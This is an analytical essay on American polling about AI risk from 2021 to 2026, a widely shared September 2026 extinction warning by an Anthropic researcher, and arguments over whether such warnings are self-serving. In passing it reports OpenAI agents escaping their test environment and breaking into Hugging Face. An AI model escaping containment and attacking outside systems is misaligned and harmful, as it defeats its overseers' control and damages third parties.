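The Pew Research Center has an even longer series. Since 2021 it has asked whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. McClain and Park (2026), in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, report the latest round, a survey of 3,488 adults in June 2026. These are the percentages who were more concerned than excited:

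| Age | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All adults | 37 | 38 | 52 | 51 | 50 | 52 |
| 18–29 | 31 | 29 | 42 | 39 | 47 | 55 |
| 30–49 | 34 | 34 | 48 | 47 | 48 | 51 |
| 50–64 | 41 | 43 | 59 | 56 | 52 | 47 |
| 65 and over | 43 | 45 | 61 | 59 | 56 | 59 |

Almost all of the increase came between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. In that time, millions of people tried ChatGPT and the first widely reported extinction warnings appeared, so an annual poll cannot separate their effects.

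Overall concern about AI has barely changed since 2023, but it has risen by 13 points among adults under 30 and fallen by 12 among those aged 50 to 64. The same warnings are unlikely to explain both changes unless the two groups hear different versions of them or judge the speakers differently. For young adults, the prospect of looking for a first job seems a simpler explanation.

Gallup's polls with Bentley University, like YouGov's, show that concern about AI fell and then rose again. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that the share of Americans who thought AI did more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then rose to 39% in 2026. Among adults under 30, the share rose from 30% in 2023 to 47% in 2026, and Pew's series shows a similar rise.

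Quinnipiac University (2026) found that the share of adults who thought AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives rose from 44% in April 2025 to 55% in March 2026. The share who expected more good fell from 38% to 34%, and the share with no answer fell from 18% to 11%. On balance, most of the increase in pessimism came from people who previously had no answer.

The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed about 1,300 people in February and March 2026 and about 1,300 in June and July. Because 1,241 people took part both times, little of any change in the results comes from differences in who answered, which affect polls that interview different people each time.

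The share who expected AI to have a negative impact on the United States over the next ten years went from 42% to 39% in four months. Among people who answered twice, the average change was a fall of 1.4 points, with a confidence interval from a fall of 5.1 to a rise of 2.3, so opinion may not have changed. But over the same four months, the share who opposed new data centres, the buildings that house AI's computers, in their own area rose from 49% to 61%, which is far too large a rise to be chance.

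### How wording changes the answer

Pollsters get similar answers when they ask similar questions. In early 2026, Pew, Annenberg and YouGov asked about AI's effect on society or the country, and 40%, 42% and 46% of respondents, respectively, expected it to be negative. Answers to questions about extinction vary much more.

In a poll for Yahoo, YouGov (2025) asked 1,770 Americans how likely several predictions about AI were to come true "at some point in the future". In a separate poll, YouGov (2025) asked people to choose up to three of the most likely causes of human extinction from a list. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports the results of a poll in which The Argument, an online magazine, asked 3,008 registered voters whether AI was likely to drive humanity extinct.

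| Answer | Date | Share |
|---|---|---|
| AI is likely to destroy humanity | October 2025 | 53% |
| I am concerned that AI will end the human race | Spring 2026 | 45% |
| Humanity is likely to go extinct because of AI | May–June 2026 | 27% |
| Robots or AI are among the most likely causes of extinction | August 2025 | 16% |

The 53% and 27% results are only seven months apart, and no repeated question shows concern halving in that time, so most of the difference must come from the questions and the samples. "Destroy humanity" can mean something short of extinction, such as ruining what makes life human. The Yahoo question also had no "not sure" option, so people without an opinion had to choose a side.

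Some respondents do not seem to have thought about it much. In the same list, 61% thought it likely that AI would never surpass human intelligence, and 63% that it would become too intellectually advanced for humans to control. These shares add up to 124%, so at least 24% of respondents must have called both predictions likely, although the predictions nearly contradict each other.

People can also be concerned about a danger they think is unlikely. The 16% figure does not mean that only 16% of people think AI could end humanity, because someone worried about AI may have chosen nuclear war (as 55% did), climate change and a pandemic instead.

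YouGov tested its own question after critics objected to the April 2023 poll. Earlier questions in that poll, about machines overtaking human intelligence and a pause in AI development, could have made people fearful. In the second poll, YouGov removed the question about intelligence, moved the one about the pause to the end and put AI on a list of nine possible causes of extinction. It also let people call extinction by AI impossible, which 10% did, and did not ask how concerned they were. The result was again 46%.

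AI came fifth on the list of threats. Two-thirds of people were concerned about nuclear weapons ending humanity, 53% about a pandemic, 52% about climate change and a quarter about an alien invasion. Only 43% were concerned about the end of the human race from any cause, although this includes extinction by AI and so should worry people at least as much. Similarly, 41% in another YouGov survey were concerned that "a technology" would end the human race. Naming a specific cause seems to raise concern, so a poll question can itself make people more worried.

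The same April poll included an experiment on a claim by technologists. Everyone answered a question about whether they supported a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development, but YouGov randomly gave them one of three versions:

- The first gave no arguments, and 57% supported a pause.
- Another mentioned that over 1,000 technology leaders had called for a pause because of "profound risks to society and humanity", and 61% supported one.
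- The last added that critics thought the leaders had overstated the risks and that AI could bring enormous benefits, and 60% supported a pause.

Neither the warning nor the accusation of exaggeration made much difference, but with about 330 people per version, YouGov could easily have missed a difference of less than 7 points.

Poll results also depend on the answers offered. In 2026 Quinnipiac found that 55% of respondents expected more harm than good from AI, but Gallup found 39%. Gallup let people say that AI does equal amounts of both, and 52% did. The subject differed too, as Quinnipiac asked about people's day-to-day lives and Gallup asked about society.

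### Concern without priority

In The Argument's poll, 27% of voters thought AI was likely to cause extinction, but only 6% named AI as one of the two issues most important to them. A quarter of all voters thought extinction was likely but did not rank AI as important.

That leaves about 2 of the 27 points for voters who thought extinction likely and ranked AI as important, or roughly 7% of those who thought extinction likely. Among all voters, 6% ranked AI as important. The calculation is rough because the figures are rounded, but it suggests that voters who expect AI to end humanity are hardly any more likely than voters as a whole to treat AI as a political priority.

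Jain argues that the danger stays theoretical for voters until they see its effects in their own lives. Voters in the poll opposed banning automation in most industries, but they did not oppose a ban in software engineering and manufacturing, where AI is already most common. Annenberg's result on data centres fits this explanation. Alternatively, many people may not believe in the risk of extinction firmly enough to act on it, as the contradictory answers to Yahoo's questions suggest. Or they may believe in it but see nothing useful to do with their vote, and fear appeals tend to be weaker in that situation.

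Each month, Gallup (2026) phones about 1,200 adults and, without mentioning AI, asks them to name the country's most important problem in their own words. From January to July 2026, the category "Advancement of computers/technology" reached 1% in April and rounded to zero in every other month. It is hard for any long-term danger to score high on this question. Environment, pollution and climate change together never got above 1% either, and some people worried about AI may have said "unemployment" instead.

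Extinction also ranks low among worries about AI itself. In YouGov's spring 2026 poll, 18% of people were very concerned about extinction, compared with 63% for misleading deepfakes and 45% for the replacement of human jobs. Of the 15 effects other than extinction in the poll, the reinforcement of social biases worried people least, with 37% very concerned.

More people also expect AI to harm society than to harm individuals. In an October 2025 survey of 2,519 adults (University of Wisconsin–Madison, 2026), 48.6% thought AI was very or extremely risky for society, and 34.7% thought it was for the average American. In YouGov's 2026 poll, 46% expected negative effects on society and 28% expected them on their own lives. This gap may help explain why people give AI in general a low priority, but not why they would give extinction a low priority, since extinction would affect everyone.

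### Trust in AI, companies and government

Trust in AI's answers has changed less than concern about its effects. Quinnipiac found that 22% of adults trusted information from AI most or almost all of the time in April 2025 and 21% did in March 2026, while the share expecting more harm than good from AI rose by 11 points. In YouGov's polls, the share who did not trust AI much or at all to provide accurate information rose from 43% in March 2025 to 50% that June, then fell to 45% in spring 2026. Trust also depends on more than accuracy. Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac University, noted that most people would want a human involved in reading medical scans even if AI were proven more accurate.

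The AI company Anthropic (2026) had YouGov survey 51,993 people aged 16 and over in November and December 2025. Only 15% trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used, compared with 20% for the federal government and 43% for independent experts. Anthropic chose the questions, but it has no obvious reason to make its own industry look untrustworthy, and other polls also show low trust. Gallup found that 27% of Americans trusted businesses some or a lot to use AI responsibly in 2026, down from 31% in 2025. Among adults under 30, the share fell from 30% to 20%.

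Anthropic's question is about who should decide, not who tells the truth. None of these polls included a question about whether the people who warn about AI are honest or exaggerate. The closest was Quinnipiac's question about whether the people or organisations leading AI development represent the respondent's interests. The share who said no rose from 37% to 47%, and the share who said yes stayed at 5%.

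Trust in the government to regulate AI depends heavily on party. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) is a Pew survey of 5,119 adults from February 2026. The share with little or no confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI effectively rose from 62% in 2024 to 67%. Among Democrats it rose from 54% to 74%, while among Republicans it fell from 70% to 61%. The parties probably moved in opposite directions mainly because a Republican president took office in between.

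Confidence in American companies followed the same pattern. Overall, 59% had little or no confidence in them to develop and use AI responsibly, the same as in 2024, but the share rose from 59% to 65% among Democrats and fell from 60% to 53% among Republicans. The rise among Democrats probably has more to do with party politics than with the companies' behaviour or claims.

CBS News' *most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* (2026) reports a May poll of 2,064 adults in which two-thirds thought government policy would not ensure that AI is used appropriately. Large majorities also thought AI companies were promoting AI to gain power and replace workers.

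### What the trends can say about the claims

In *The AI Industry Has Fumbled Its Public Image*, Tangermann (2026) cites the rise in concern that Pew measured, from 37% to 52%, to argue that the industry's "fearmongering" and "out-of-touch outbursts" have alienated the public. The timing does not fit this argument well, because concern was already at 52% in 2023 and was no higher after three more years of dramatic claims. Tangermann also concludes that people trust AI less the more they see of it, but Pew asked about concern and excitement, not trust.

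Too much else changed in the same years to isolate the effect of the claims. Gottfried and colleagues found that the share of adults who use chatbots rose from 33% in 2024 to 49% in 2026, although the wording of the question changed slightly. It is unclear whether wider use should raise or lower concern. In April 2023, 63% of people who often used AI tools were at least somewhat concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 37% of people who never used them. But by late 2025, the heaviest users in Anthropic's survey were less worried than the general public about every harm on its list.

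Fear for jobs also grew. McClain and Park report that 71% of adults in 2026 expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024. Data centres became a local political issue, and there were real incidents, such as an OpenAI model's escape, which Engagious described to its focus groups.

Even an effective claim could be invisible in a national poll, because many people never hear it:

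change in the national figure = share of people who hear the claim × average change among them

If a fifth of the public heard a warning and concern rose by 10 points among them, the national figure would rise by only 2 points. By the rule of thumb for sample sizes, detecting that would take about 10,000 people in each poll, roughly nine times as many as in most YouGov polls. A warning that reached half the public and raised concern by 20 points among them would raise the national figure by 10 points, which should have shown up in these series if it lasted. It is therefore unlikely that any single warning before September 2026 had a large, lasting effect, unless something else was lowering concern at the same time. The polls provide little evidence about small or brief effects.

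Pollsters could learn more by interviewing the same people shortly before and after a prominent warning and asking whether they had heard it. Annenberg has the right kind of sample, but it asked people how much they had heard about AI, not whether they had heard any particular claim. Comparing people who had heard a claim with those who hadn't would remove the effect of anything that influenced both groups equally. It would not correct for the possibility that people who follow AI news also react more strongly to other things they read there. The warning of September 2026 makes this comparison easier because it reached a mass audience on a known date.

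## September 2026: a one-in-ten warning reaches a mass audience

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage when an AI model learns from large amounts of text. In seven short posts, he accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" by racing to build AI that can improve itself, and wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

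The thread contains no probability. In much of it, Coxon tried to explain why people with such a belief would go on building AI. He wrote that many people at OpenAI have not grasped how much is at stake, while those at Anthropic understand the danger but think nobody else will act responsibly. He was hopeful that American companies could agree to slow down, but thought preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on making models more capable.

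### The replies

The number came from Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment science, who replied the same night. His post, quoted in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), begins "Jacob is correct here". Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at over 10%, and added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for keeping superintelligence in line with human intentions. Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic safety team, wrote in a personal capacity that more senior employees at AI companies tend to be more concerned. He said developers carry on because of commercial incentives and fear of less responsible rivals.

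People soon ran the two claims together. Coxon gave a deadline about four years away but no probability, while Hubinger gave a probability over ten years. In *I Agree With Jacob*, paddo (2026) wrote that Hubinger had put extinction at "over 10% this decade", which is a bolder claim than the one he made and much the same mistake as Shendruk's "by 2030". Axios pointed out that nobody was calling present AI an imminent threat and that the researchers feared what would happen once systems could improve themselves, a condition that was also easy to lose.

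The story reached television within a day. Fox interviewed Coxon on 9 September, and NBC News, TIME and Variety ran similar stories, according to The Daily Wire (2026), a conservative outlet that blamed "AI hysteria" for the attention. Some of the field's best-known researchers sided with Coxon. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) reports that Paul Christiano, who used to lead OpenAI's alignment work and joined its board that week, saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term. Amodei published a plan to keep building AI, and wrote that he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him".

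Politicians responded almost as fast. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that within about 48 hours Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, had called the risk "scary as hell" and a former British Treasury minister had asked for an international treaty on superintelligence. Senator Bernie Sanders, who had proposed a ban on superintelligence, called his colleagues to a briefing. President Trump played down the fears.

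### Why this warning spread

Figures like Hubinger's were not new. Hinton's 10% to 20% had been in the newspapers since 2023. Amodei's 25% dated from September 2025 and, according to The Washington Times (2026), covered severe job disruption and dangerous misuse as well as loss of control. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had written only a week before Coxon's thread that "no one is prepared" for a continued rapid rise in machine intelligence. Lichtenberg counts at least five resignations or mass statements about safety at the leading companies since 2023, and the three for which he gives view counts differ enormously in reach:

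| Who resigned | When | What the post warned of | Views on X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jan Leike, OpenAI | May 2024 | Safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" | 6.1 million |
| Mrinank Sharma, Anthropic | February 2026 | "The world is in peril" | About 1 million in 48 hours |
| Jacob Coxon, Anthropic | September 2026 | Companies are "gambling with our lives" | Over 100 million within days |

By 13 September, Coxon's thread had reached 169 million views, according to paddo. A view means the post appeared on a screen, so one person can account for several. Many of the viewers live outside the United States.

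Amrith Ramkumar of the Wall Street Journal told the PBS NewsHour that the warning drew wide attention because Coxon was leaving the industry, had worked at two of the top companies and no longer had "skin in the game". The first two points are true, but Leike and Sharma had also left leading companies over safety. The third is only partly true. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that Coxon left Anthropic after four months, two months before his shares there would have vested, but that he still holds shares in OpenAI.

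News of the lost shares can't have started the spread, because Coxon told Axios about them the day after he posted, when the thread already had over 115 million views. It may have made people more willing to believe him afterwards. Fortune (2026) praised him for giving up the shares, because doing so protected him from the charge that he stood to make millions from the warning.

The warning seems to have been unusual because colleagues who stayed in their jobs confirmed it. Newport, a sceptic about such warnings, found the replies from Hubinger and Marks more shocking than the resignation, because former employees had said similar things before. This fits the reasoning about selective speakers. People who expect employees to defend their employer would be surprised to hear one say publicly that its product could kill everyone. Such a warning is weaker evidence to anyone who thinks the company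 benefits from the alarm, and some people did call the replies marketing.

Coxon's wording probably helped too. "Kill us all" needs no explanation, whereas Leike's complaint about "safety culture and processes" reads like a dispute about management. Axios compared Hubinger's figure to a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe for a new aircraft when the thread already had over 110 million views, so the comparison may have helped people understand the number but does not explain why they saw it.

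Lichtenberg's main explanation is timing. When Hinton left Google in 2023, data centres were not yet a political issue. Opposition to them became a majority view in February and March 2026. By September, a Reuters/Ipsos survey found that 64% of respondents did not think building them rapidly was a good thing, and 77% worried about electricity prices. People who already disliked the companies may have been more ready to believe the worst about them. But Sharma resigned just as opinion was turning and reached an audience about a hundredth the size of Coxon's. Anger about an electricity bill is also not an obvious reason to share a post about extinction.

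Chance may explain much of the warning's reach. Lichtenberg cites the term "availability cascade", which Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein use for the process by which a belief comes to seem more plausible because people keep hearing it. In a related process, an information cascade, people set aside their own judgement and copy what everyone else appears to think. Such cascades can start for trivial reasons, such as which accounts share a post first. They can spread false claims as easily as true ones, so the size of Coxon's audience is not evidence that he was right.

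These explanations are all conjecture. Only one of the five episodes reached a mass audience, and anything unique to it, from its wording to the month it happened, would explain its reach equally well.

### What the polls found

Within a week, Politico, an American political news outlet, was running a poll. Public First, a London firm, conducted it online with 2,064 American adults from 13 to 15 September, according to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026). Of those polled, 17% called the risk that advanced AI could eventually destroy humanity "almost certain", 20% called it "significant" and 26% called it moderate, a total of 63%.

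The 17% of Americans who called extinction almost certain expressed a far more extreme view than Hubinger's warning, so accepting the one-in-ten figure would hardly explain their answer. Some may have already held that view, and others may have wanted to show how strongly they felt. The 63% also includes people who think the danger is quite small, because "moderate risk" is a reasonable description of one chance in ten.

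Later polls used different questions. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, found that 38% of adults were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. The Associated Press poll with NORC, a research organisation, appeared on 8 October and covered the pace of AI's development. The nearest earlier figure for that question comes from YouGov (2026).

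| Subject of the question | After 8 September 2026 | Nearest earlier result |
|---|---|---|
| AI destroying humanity | 63% see at least a moderate risk (Politico) | 53% thought it likely (YouGov for Yahoo, October 2025) |
| AI and human survival | 73% concerned that AI could threaten it (Quinnipiac University Poll) | 45% concerned that AI will end the human race (YouGov, spring 2026) |
| AI in day-to-day life | 53% expect more harm than good (Quinnipiac University Poll) | 55% (same question, March 2026) |
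| Pace of development | 64% too fast (Ortutay and Sanders) | 71% too fast (YouGov, May 2026) |

The jump from 45% to 73% compares answers to two very different questions. Quinnipiac asked about systems that "could potentially threaten" survival, which is easier to worry about than AI that "will cause" the end of the human race. Earlier polls on whether AI would destroy humanity had already differed by almost as much because of their wording and samples.

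The only comparison in the table that uses identical wording shows no increase in concern. The share of Americans who expected AI to do them more harm than good was 55% in March and 53% in September, and 34% expected more good both times. If the extinction warning had made people think worse of AI in general, as the dire articles did in Hou and colleagues' experiment, the share expecting harm should have risen. The "too fast" result doesn't suggest a rise either, although results from two pollsters asking different questions can easily differ by 7 points.

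CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. But when Quinnipiac asked people to choose, after three weeks of headlines about extinction, 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to do harm and 33% about AI agents doing it by themselves.

People also wanted restraint, though how much depended on the options pollsters gave them. When Politico offered two options, 48% preferred to pause development because AI is "good enough", while 31% preferred to continue. When Quinnipiac offered four, 47% wanted companies to slow down and 30% wanted them to stop until someone could evaluate the safety of powerful systems. CBS News concluded from its own poll that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it. The poll also found optimism about scientific advances.

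Quinnipiac found that 45% of adults had no trust at all in the people who run AI companies, 29% had little, and 24% had some or a lot. This doesn't establish whether the warning reduced trust, but the result is close to one from before the warning, when 27% of Americans told Gallup that they trusted businesses some or a lot to use AI responsibly. Despite this low trust, about half of Politico's respondents believed that leaders who warn of extinction mean it.

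### A new partisan gap

Concern about AI used to be bipartisan, and the Annenberg Public Policy Center still described it that way after its survey in early 2026. Democrats had, if anything, been more favorable toward AI. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* (2026) found that in late 2024, 56% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans were confident that AI would act in the public interest.

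By September 2026, liberals had become more worried than conservatives about AI ending humanity. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* shows that concern among liberals rose from 42% in 2023 to 61%, while concern among conservatives went from 45% to 44%. If each poll included about 300 liberals, the margin of error for the change would be around 8 points, so a 19-point rise is very unlikely to be chance.

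Other questions from 2026 show gaps of different sizes. The left-hand column of figures gives liberals, Democrats or people who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024, and the next gives conservatives, Republicans or Trump voters:

| Answer | Date | Left | Right | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned that AI will end humanity (YouGov) | 2023 | 42% | 45% | −3 |
| Concerned that a technology will end the human race (YouGov) | March 2026 | 46% | 37% | 9 |
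| AI is advancing too quickly (YouGov) | 29 May–1 June 2026 | 71% | 66% | 5 |
| At least a moderate risk that AI destroys humanity (Politico) | 13–15 September 2026 | 70% | 60% | 10 |
| Pause AI development (Politico) | 13–15 September 2026 | 58% | 44% | 14 |
| Concerned that AI will end humanity (YouGov) | September 2026 | 61% | 44% | 17 |

The widest gap between Democrats and Republicans, 24 points, comes from YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), a poll from 18 to 21 September. It found that 53% of Democrats called the risks of AI very serious, compared with 45% of Independents and 29% of Republicans. Large gaps appear after the warning, but the later questions also ask about stronger feelings, so it is hard to separate the effect of the warning from that of the questions. Most Trump voters still saw at least a moderate risk of catastrophe.

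One explanation is that people follow their party's leaders. Trump opposed a slowdown, saying it would give China an advantage, so worrying about AI became a way of disagreeing with him. Another is that the two sides believe different messengers. Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026) had suggested this before the warning, when it found that conservatives had doubts about AI executives' fears. Both could be true, since people who distrust a company's leaders have another reason to listen to a president who dismisses them.

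Conservatives' concern was only one point lower than in 2023, a difference that could easily be due to chance. If they had seen three years of warnings as false alarms, their concern should have fallen further. They seem to have discounted the warnings without becoming much more relaxed about AI.

### How much the warning changed

Coxon's thread came during an unusually alarming summer. In July, OpenAI agents escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI then paused parts of its most advanced development, and Coxon called the attack a warning shot. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) describes company leaders asking for a slowdown and the administration replying, "We can't pause." Quinnipiac's introduction to its September results mentioned warnings about "rogue AI agents", a phrase that fits the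 break-in at least as well as the thread.

Public opinion was already turning against AI. Rutgers found that the share of Americans who were angry about AI rose from 19% in late 2024 to 30% in August 2026. By then, half said they were worried about AI, as did 48% of daily users.

The partisan figures allow a rough calculation. Between 2023 and September 2026, the gap in concern between liberals and conservatives went from −3 to 17 points, a swing of 20. In March 2026, Democrats were already 9 points more concerned than Republicans about technology ending the human race. If the two questions are comparable, 12 points of the swing happened before the warning:

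9 − (−3) = 12 points by March, leaving 17 − 9 = 8 points for everything since

Liberals usually differ more from conservatives than Democrats do from Republicans, so the true gap in March was probably larger and the remainder smaller than 8 points. That remainder would have to cover the Hugging Face attack, the executives' appeals and the election campaign as well as Coxon and Hubinger. However, the March question was about technology in general, and a question that named AI might have shown a smaller gap, which would leave a larger remainder.

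If liberals are about a quarter of adults and nobody else changed their mind, a 19-point rise among them would add about 5 points to the national total, slightly less than the 5.7-point difference needed to tell two ordinary YouGov polls apart. Worry about AI was also increasing in Britain, according to YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI*, which followed the same week's warnings. This makes it less likely that American party politics explains all of the change, though British people had also heard about Hugging Face.

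The warning clearly changed what people talked about. It probably raised concern about extinction somewhat, mostly among people on the left, but there is little sign that it changed their view of AI in everyday life.

### October and the midterm campaign

Most of the polls on extinction were taken in the three weeks after the thread, when the news was fresh. Concern has declined before, with YouGov's measure of concern about extinction falling by 10 points between spring 2023 and late 2024. In an Associated Press poll in October, most people still wanted AI to slow down, but most had also wanted that in May, so the poll does little to show whether September's alarm lasted.

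The October poll is more useful for judging how much priority voters give AI. Ortutay and Sanders found that 67% of adults disapproved of Trump's handling of AI, yet few thought either party had an advantage on the issue. An issue is unlikely to decide many votes if voters see no difference between the parties on it. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in rural Minnesota, told them that his main concern was losing his job, and imagined a "train of self-driving trucks" running day and night on the motorway. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026), from the same month, describes a hypothetical reader who hears the warning and, within the hour, opens a chatbot to draft an email. This guess about behaviour is plausible, since 85% of chatbot users in the October 2025 Yahoo poll found the tools at least somewhat helpful.

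Coxon gave the public little to do. Fortune complained that he appealed mainly to other AI researchers, urging them to consider whether to continue their work, while the suggestion to phone a legislator came from other people on social media. Fear appeals work better when they assure people that they can act effectively against the threat, so this omission may have reduced the thread's political effect.

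Ortutay and Sanders report that data centres were prominent in major races as the November midterm elections approached. According to Lichtenberg, the Republican governor of Texas and the Democratic governor of Pennsylvania had both moved over the summer to pause or restrict new ones, although each had earlier welcomed the industry. Both moves came before Coxon's thread, and opposition to data centres seems to have more to do with electricity prices than with extinction, so their prominence in the campaign is not evidence that the warning had made extinction a priority for voters.

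## Whether warnings are heard as self-interest

When Hubinger put the chance of extinction above 10%, some people took it as an admission and others as advertising, because he works for a company that sells AI. Which one they believed depended on why they thought he spoke. Psychologists have studied how people guess at such motives since the 1960s, and their results help explain how people can believe a warning and still distrust the person who gives it.

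### How people judge a motive

In the early 1970s the psychologist Harold Kelley described two habits people have when they explain someone's behaviour. In what he called discounting, listeners see less reason to believe a claim if self-interest is enough to explain why the speaker made it. In augmentation, they see more reason to believe it if the speaker stands to lose by making it. Both habits are consistent with Bayes' rule, since people who lose by speaking are less likely to raise a false alarm.

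Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams had already tested the idea in 1966. They gave students a newspaper interview about how strict the courts should be. Some students read that the speaker was Joe "the Shoulder" Napolitano, a convicted drug smuggler, and others read that he was a respected public official. When the smuggler argued for leniency, the students' opinions moved slightly the other way. When he argued for stricter courts, he was as persuasive as the official.

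In 1978 Alice Eagly, Wendy Wood and Shelly Chaiken distinguished two reasons for doubting a speaker. Knowledge bias prevents someone from seeing the facts accurately, while reporting bias prevents someone from stating them honestly. Students read a politician's speech attacking a company for polluting a river. The researchers told some students that the politician had a pro-business or pro-environment background, and others that the audience was pro-business or pro-environment. The speech was more persuasive when this information had led students to expect the opposite opinion.

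An honest person can still have a skewed view of the facts. Laura Wallace, Duane Wegener and Richard Petty found in 2020 that people treat bias and dishonesty as separate faults, and that a speaker who seems biased loses credibility even with listeners who think the speaker is honest.

Claiming a noble motive can also backfire. In experiments that Gerdien de Vries and colleagues published in 2015, people read about an energy company investing in environmental measures. They suspected it of greenwashing more when it gave an environmental reason for the investment than when it gave an economic one. People may be similarly suspicious of an AI company that says it issues warnings purely for humanity's sake.

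People who know about a motive don't always correct for it enough. In 2005 Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore asked participants to guess the value of a jar of coins, with help from advisers who had seen it more closely. Advisers who were paid more when the participant's guess was accurate suggested about $16 on average. Advisers who were paid more when the guess was high suggested about $20 if participants didn't know of the incentive, and about $24 if they did. Participants who knew guessed about $18, compared with $14 when advisers were paid for accuracy. They discounted the advice, but by less than the advisers had inflated it.

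### Why the same sentence can be heard both ways

The speaker in Walster and colleagues' study was a criminal, so the students could easily see that he would want short prison sentences. An AI company's interests are less obvious, because people disagree about what it wants its customers, investors and regulators to believe.

Newport read the September statements as an admission by employees of an American company that they were building a "weapon of mass destruction", probably could not prevent an accident with it and did not intend to stop. Richard Seymour took the opposite view in *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (Jacobin, 2026), arguing that insiders who warn of extinction mean that their own work is "maximally important" and needs unprecedented investment.

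Listeners who agree with Newport that the warning hurts the company should believe it more, while those who agree with Seymour that it is profitable should believe it less. A bigger number does not show which reading is right, because it makes the warning more damning as a confession and more impressive as an advertisement. If both kinds of listener exist, a higher p(doom) could drive their opinions further apart while the average stays much the same.

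### The critics' case

Lee Vinsel, a historian of technology, coined the word "criti-hype" in 2021 for criticism that relies on the hype it attacks. His targets were mainly academics and journalists who accept a seller's account of what a technology can do but call it terrible instead of wonderful. Seymour goes further, arguing that the sellers themselves supply the frightening version, which implies that a machine that could destroy everyone must also be worth a large share of society's money.

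In *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, an article in The Intercept, Lennard (2026) treats the executives' sincerity as irrelevant. She calls talk of existential risk a "highly convenient" way to avoid dealing with known harms. She also finds the timing suspicious, since the warnings came when opposition to data centres and AI in classrooms was growing in both parties.

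The science writer Philip Ball thinks the problem is who gets to define the subject. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI* (Prospect, October 2026), he argues that Silicon Valley has spread a myth of exceptional men who build things the rest of us can't understand, and that interviewers therefore don't know how to challenge them. When Hinton told the BBC's Newsnight that Hubinger's estimate was "not unreasonable", the presenter could only reply, "Wow. Oh my god."

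In *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* (2026), Ball accepts that the researchers Coxon and Hubinger acted in good faith, but complains that nobody asked how Hubinger had arrived at his number. He also objects to promises, such as the forecast by Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind that AI could eliminate all disease in about a decade.

Karpf (2026) takes a similar view in *The A.I. Industry will never rein itself in*. He is sure that the insiders believe what they say, but sees no reason for anyone else to believe it. He writes that nearly everyone in AI safety also belongs to the Rationalist community, an intellectual movement with strong roots in the San Francisco Bay Area. In Eagly and colleagues' terms, Karpf and Ball suspect knowledge bias, while people who call the warnings a marketing stunt suspect reporting bias.

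Critics also argue that fear leads to laws that suit the largest companies. Bode, in *Selling You The End Of The World*, argues that doomsday scenarios exist to scare lawmakers into passing laws that free the industry from oversight. Matthew Petti, in Reason's *The 'AI safety' movement is making AI less safe* (2026), writes that fear of superintelligence is making AI "less transparent and more consolidated".

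Legum (2026), in *Is AI safety a smokescreen?*, examined Amodei's September proposals. Amodei wanted outside evaluators to have access similar to an employee's to the companies' models and training, and wanted the companies to agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. He has also called for government regulation. Legum calls these remedies "relatively toothless" and sees no substantive sign that Anthropic is slowing its own work.

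Rules can favour big companies because some costs don't depend on a company's size. In an invented example, a compulsory safety evaluation costing $20 million would take 0.2% of the revenue of a company that earns $10 billion a year and 40% of the revenue of one that earns $50 million. An executive could therefore sincerely want a rule and still profit from it. The critics' complaints are also in tension, because truly toothless rules would not keep many rivals out.

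The evidence for the critics' claims about the warnings' effects is mixed. Jacobin says the warnings haven't hurt business, while Lennard acknowledges that AI stocks fell during the latest round of them. A few days of share prices can't show which is right about the effect on business. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments found little sign that headlines about extinction distract readers from present harms, but they did not measure what powerful people choose to discuss, which is mostly what Lennard's argument is about. Data centres stayed prominent in the midterm campaign after the warning, so any attempt to distract from them did not work very well.

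### Alexander's reply

The fullest reply is the blogger Scott Alexander's October essay *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026). He considers the suspicions that the warnings are a plot to advertise the product, to distract people from its present harms, or to win regulation that shuts out competitors, and he calls all three "clearly false".

His first argument is that people with no stake in the companies are just as worried. He cites a 2024 survey by Grace and colleagues of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics with no company affiliation. More than half thought there was at least a 10% chance of human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, and 72% wanted safety research to have higher priority. Yoshua Bengio, who shared computing's highest honour with Hinton and LeCun, also began campaigning about AI's dangers in 2023.

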